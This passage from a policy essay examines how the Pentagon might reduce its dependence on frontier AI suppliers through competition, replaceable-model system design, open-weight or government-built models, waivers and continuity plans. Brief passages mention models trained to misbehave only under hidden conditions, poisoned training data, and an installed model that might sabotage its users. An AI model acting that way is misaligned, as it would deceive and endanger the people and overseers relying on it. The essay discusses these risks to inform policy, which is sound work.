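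Smaller companies have also gained from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that the military asked Smack Technologies, which has 19 employees, for more demonstrations and faster progress. A company of that size cannot pay to train a frontier model, so it can replace one only for narrow tasks or by adapting a model that someone else trained.

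Each extra supplier adds to the cost of accreditation and testing, which must be repeated for every new version. In return, the Pentagon can replace a supplier faster when one fails, and it has some protection if it chooses a developer that falls behind its rivals.

A government can also try to keep the market competitive. Corrigan (2025) warns in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the American industry could become a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. He cites the faulty CrowdStrike security software that disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies in July 2024. A monoculture would be especially harmful under a licensing law, because a fault that made one model fail a required test would probably make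 the others fail too. Developers that used different methods would be less likely to fail together, so variety could give some protection that adding similar suppliers would not.

Corrigan recommends more competition among providers of computing power, fairer conditions for companies that build models and applications, and open access to the platforms that distribute them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world cloud market in early 2024, and most commercial developers depend on at least one of them. So the Pentagon could buy from three developers and still lose access to all three if they shared a cloud host.

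Corrigan argues that shielding the largest technology companies from regulation would make them complacent and leave the government unable to act when their interests differ from the country's. He accepts that these companies are a critical national asset, but disagrees with critics of competition policy who want them protected because they believe only very large companies can keep the United States ahead of China. He cites the 1956 settlement of the AT&T antitrust case, which opened more than 7,800 patents to other companies. Economists found that the settlement increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%, and some credit it with starting the American semiconductor industry. The Pentagon had wanted the government to drop the case, yet the armed forces later relied heavily on semiconductors. Corrigan also notes that too much competition can discourage innovation by leaving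 companies with little profit to invest, so breaking up developers would not always give the military better models.

### Designing systems so that models can be replaced

A second supplier is of little use if the surrounding software works only with the first supplier's model. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design that treats models as replaceable parts. Their aim is for the state to control six things:

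1. which of a model's outputs may inform which military actions;
2. which model handles each task;
3. when a version changes;
4. when a model refuses a task or refers it to a more senior person;
5. the records of what happened;
6. the final approval of any action.

A system with a person in the loop can still fail this standard, because a supplier's rules may determine which options that person sees.

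In the proposed system, data enters with a record of where it came from. One or more commercial models analyse it and return their results in a common format. Software that the state controls then chooses between models, checks the confidence level of their results and switches to a fallback if necessary. Further checks apply the military's own rules and send difficult cases to human reviewers. No model can trigger an attack or another serious action, because an authorised person has to approve it. The system logs the model, version and prompt so that staff can trace errors.

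A common format for models' results would probably have made replacing Claude quicker, because the programs that received those results could have stayed the same. The customer could also "pin" the version it had tested, keeping it until ready to change, and return to it if an update performed worse. Wei and Shu want buyers to ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. An armed force could find out by switching off a model during an exercise.

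Wei and Shu report no experiments testing the design, and they withhold its internal methods as trade secrets. A common format can't make two models behave alike, so staff would still have to revise prompts and check the new model for mistakes. Systems built to make models easy to replace may have to give up features that only one model offers.

The state would also need to own the software that manages the models. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, although taxpayers paid for its development. The Pentagon can replace a model inside Maven, but it relies on Palantir to do so. Toh and Mullins argue that the government should rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee its AI infrastructure, starting with the data systems that models draw on, though they accept that this would be less efficient at first.

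NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes a sudden cut-off less likely but doesn't guarantee access to the next model.

A developer that the Pentagon can quickly replace has little power to resist a safety law. The drawback for the public is that it also has little power to refuse to help with surveillance. Under Wei and Shu's design, the state would decide what a model refuses to do, so any outside limit on military use would have to come from legislation.

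### Open-weight models on government computers

Dahlgren favoured open-weight models mainly because several contractors could maintain them. The Anthropic dispute prompted Robert Dees, a retired army major general, to make a different case for them. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) argues that renting closed models gives a few private companies a veto over military policy, and that the government should invest in open models it can inspect, change and run itself.

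Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. The difference in scores was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind.

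The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Military tasks are more like the private tests, so the longer estimates are probably a better guide to what the armed forces would lose.

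The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is particularly important in cyber operations, where the military need for frontier models is strongest. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found that open-weight models matched closed ones released four or five months earlier, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in October, using a broader cyber index. A model six months old may miss software flaws that an adversary's newer model can find.

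The strongest open-weight models are also Chinese. GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, ranked first among them in Epoch AI's October data, and CAISI judged that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, still performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tests, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

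The US Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and Congress later ordered the Pentagon to remove the company's AI from its systems. These measures may not cover every Chinese model or research use. But even without a ban, the Pentagon would have good reason to keep a Chinese model out of a targeting system, because a developer can train a model to misbehave only in particular circumstances, and the buyer may not be able to detect this.

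American alternatives include Reflection's work and Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that the start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026, according to Tunguz (2026). But if Chinese models lead the open-weight field, the best American models must be at least as far behind the frontier as the Chinese ones.

The quality of the substitute could decide whether a rule passes. In the earlier example, officials rejected a law with a 20% chance of stopping every frontier developer for a year because its expected defence loss of 24 exceeded its public benefit of 10. Suppose the Pentagon could install an open-weight model after one month, reducing the monthly loss from 10 to 3. The expected loss would fall to 0.2 × (10 + 11 × 3) = 8.6, and the law would pass. If the model reduced the monthly loss only to 5, the expected loss would be 13 and the law would fail. The Pentagon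 could realistically switch in one month only if it had already accredited the model and trained staff to use it.

### Models that a government trains itself

A government could escape the developers' control more completely by training its own model. NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally when a commercial product is unsuitable, and orders a plan for secure, advanced computing facilities. Dees suggests government-led projects or partnerships with research institutions. These efforts would face the same obstacles that led the Pentagon to buy commercial models.

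Security researchers have a separate reason to want military models kept apart from commercial ones. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that buyers of military systems normally require traceability, a record of every component and everyone who worked on it. Commercial models learn from huge collections of web pages and from feedback by workers whom the customer cannot identify, and an enemy could plant misleading material in either. The paper therefore suggests that governments assess whether they can build military models without basing them on commercial ones.

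They do not present this as a complete solution. A military model would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract information about its training data. They also think it may be impossible to make such models secure enough for military use. If so, the armed forces should use them less, which would reduce dependence more cheaply than building a replacement.

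A government model could also undermine the rule it was supposed to make easier to adopt. Suppose Congress paused the training of more powerful models because it feared that people would lose control of them. If the Pentagon kept training its own, the military would lose little, but the danger would continue inside a secret programme. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by using a government model that already existed when the pause began, instead of training a stronger one. The government would also become a developer, with the same incentive to excuse its own work that the Atomic Energy Commission had before Congress split it up in 1974.

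### Regulators, waivers and continuity plans

Better substitutes help only if officials consider them fairly when they decide whether to restrict a supplier. An agency that buys models will notice every delay to its own work, while a regulator with no role in purchasing is likely to give military losses less weight. The Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded SpaceX's Falcon 9 in 2024, is an example of such a regulator because it does not buy rockets for the armed forces.

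CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, could become the technical staff of such a regulator. It has tested models' abilities in cyber operations, software engineering and science, and its published assessments of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi show that useful expertise exists outside the Pentagon. The assessments are weaker evidence that CAISI is independent, because finding faults in a Chinese model does not upset an American military supplier. Moving decisions from the NSA to the Commerce Department would remove the conflict of interest with purchasing but leave another, because the department also promotes American business.

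The NSA knows about threats that a civilian agency may not, and full separation would waste that knowledge. The NSA could instead give written advice and leave the decision to the regulator. If the regulator published a summary of the advice, outsiders could see when a defence objection had changed a rule. The president could still overrule an agency within the executive branch, so Congress would have to protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal, as far as the courts allowed.

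**Waivers.** A regulator can temporarily exempt a military supplier from part of a rule while keeping the rule in force. NSPM-11 is a partial model. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to one year for urgent operations, testing and other critical needs. The agency head must personally report each exception to two White House officials within 30 days.

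The time limit and the personal responsibility are useful, but the memorandum doesn't require exceptions to be published or say whether an agency can renew them. It also concerns the Pentagon's conditions for suppliers, not rules that protect the public. A waiver from a safety law would need stronger safeguards. The regulator could publish the company's name, the waived duty and the end date. Before renewing a waiver, it could require the Pentagon to show what it had done to find a substitute.

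Publishing a waiver shows adversaries which product the armed forces cannot do without and shows the supplier how strong its bargaining position is. The regulator could publish the waiver while keeping the mission secret. But a waiver from a rule on training would also exempt the civilian model.

The Pentagon and a regulator could agree in advance on a continuity plan for cases where an order stops a developer's sales or a law pauses training. It might let the military keep its installed versions, allow security repairs, and name the model or manual procedure that would replace each critical function. The six-month phase-out of Claude worked in much the same way, although officials improvised it during a dispute. A plan made beforehand would let a regulator act against a supplier without having to answer the Pentagon's objections during a crisis.

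The plan would have to cover the possibility that the installed model is itself the danger. If investigators found that it might sabotage its users, the military should stop using it and would need a different model or trained staff to replace it. Keeping a plan ready also costs money, because the military has to run regular exercises and maintain systems it may never need.

### Could military buyers strengthen safety rules?

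These remedies are based on the assumption that the armed forces lose from regulation. But the military might support regulation, because commanders need models that work predictably, resist attack and do not leak secrets. The military would then share in the public benefit of a safety rule, which would raise B in the formula.

NSPM-11 supports part of this argument. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and directs agencies to prioritise research on these qualities. The Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies must also offer to help developers protect their most advanced technology through joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better data centre security. Civilians would benefit too, since thieves could use a stolen model against anyone. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the memorandum and the June executive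 order as a move towards a more cautious, "custodial" approach.

But the memorandum also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the newest models available "without delay". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises it for speeding up adoption while only nominally protecting constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum defines "controllability" as being able to monitor and correct a system, and "steerability" as being able to make it pursue a given set of objectives. A model could meet both standards and still be dangerous to the people its user targets.

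The Pentagon's behaviour as a buyer is better evidence of its priorities than its stated principles. In its dispute with Anthropic, it did not accept the company's doubts about Claude's reliability as a reason to keep the ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. It may, however, have believed its own policies would prevent unsafe use.

The US government's record on testing is also mixed. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned that the 2025 defence bill would roll back tests of whether contractors' products work as promised. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon spent 18 months removing barriers to AI adoption that no statute required. The article welcomes this but questions whether the department can evaluate systems before it uses them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends modernising the Pentagon's testing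 and oversight, and warns against gutting its testing capacity.

Military demand is most likely to strengthen rules on the theft of model weights, resistance to attack and basic reliability, where soldiers and civilians want much the same thing. It is unlikely to produce limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because those would restrict the military itself, or limits on the pace of development, because the Pentagon wants each new model as soon as possible. The standard testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered from the NSA and other agencies offer the clearest opportunity for wider benefit. Officials may publish them "where appropriate", and a civilian regulator could then apply the same tests to the products that everyone else uses.
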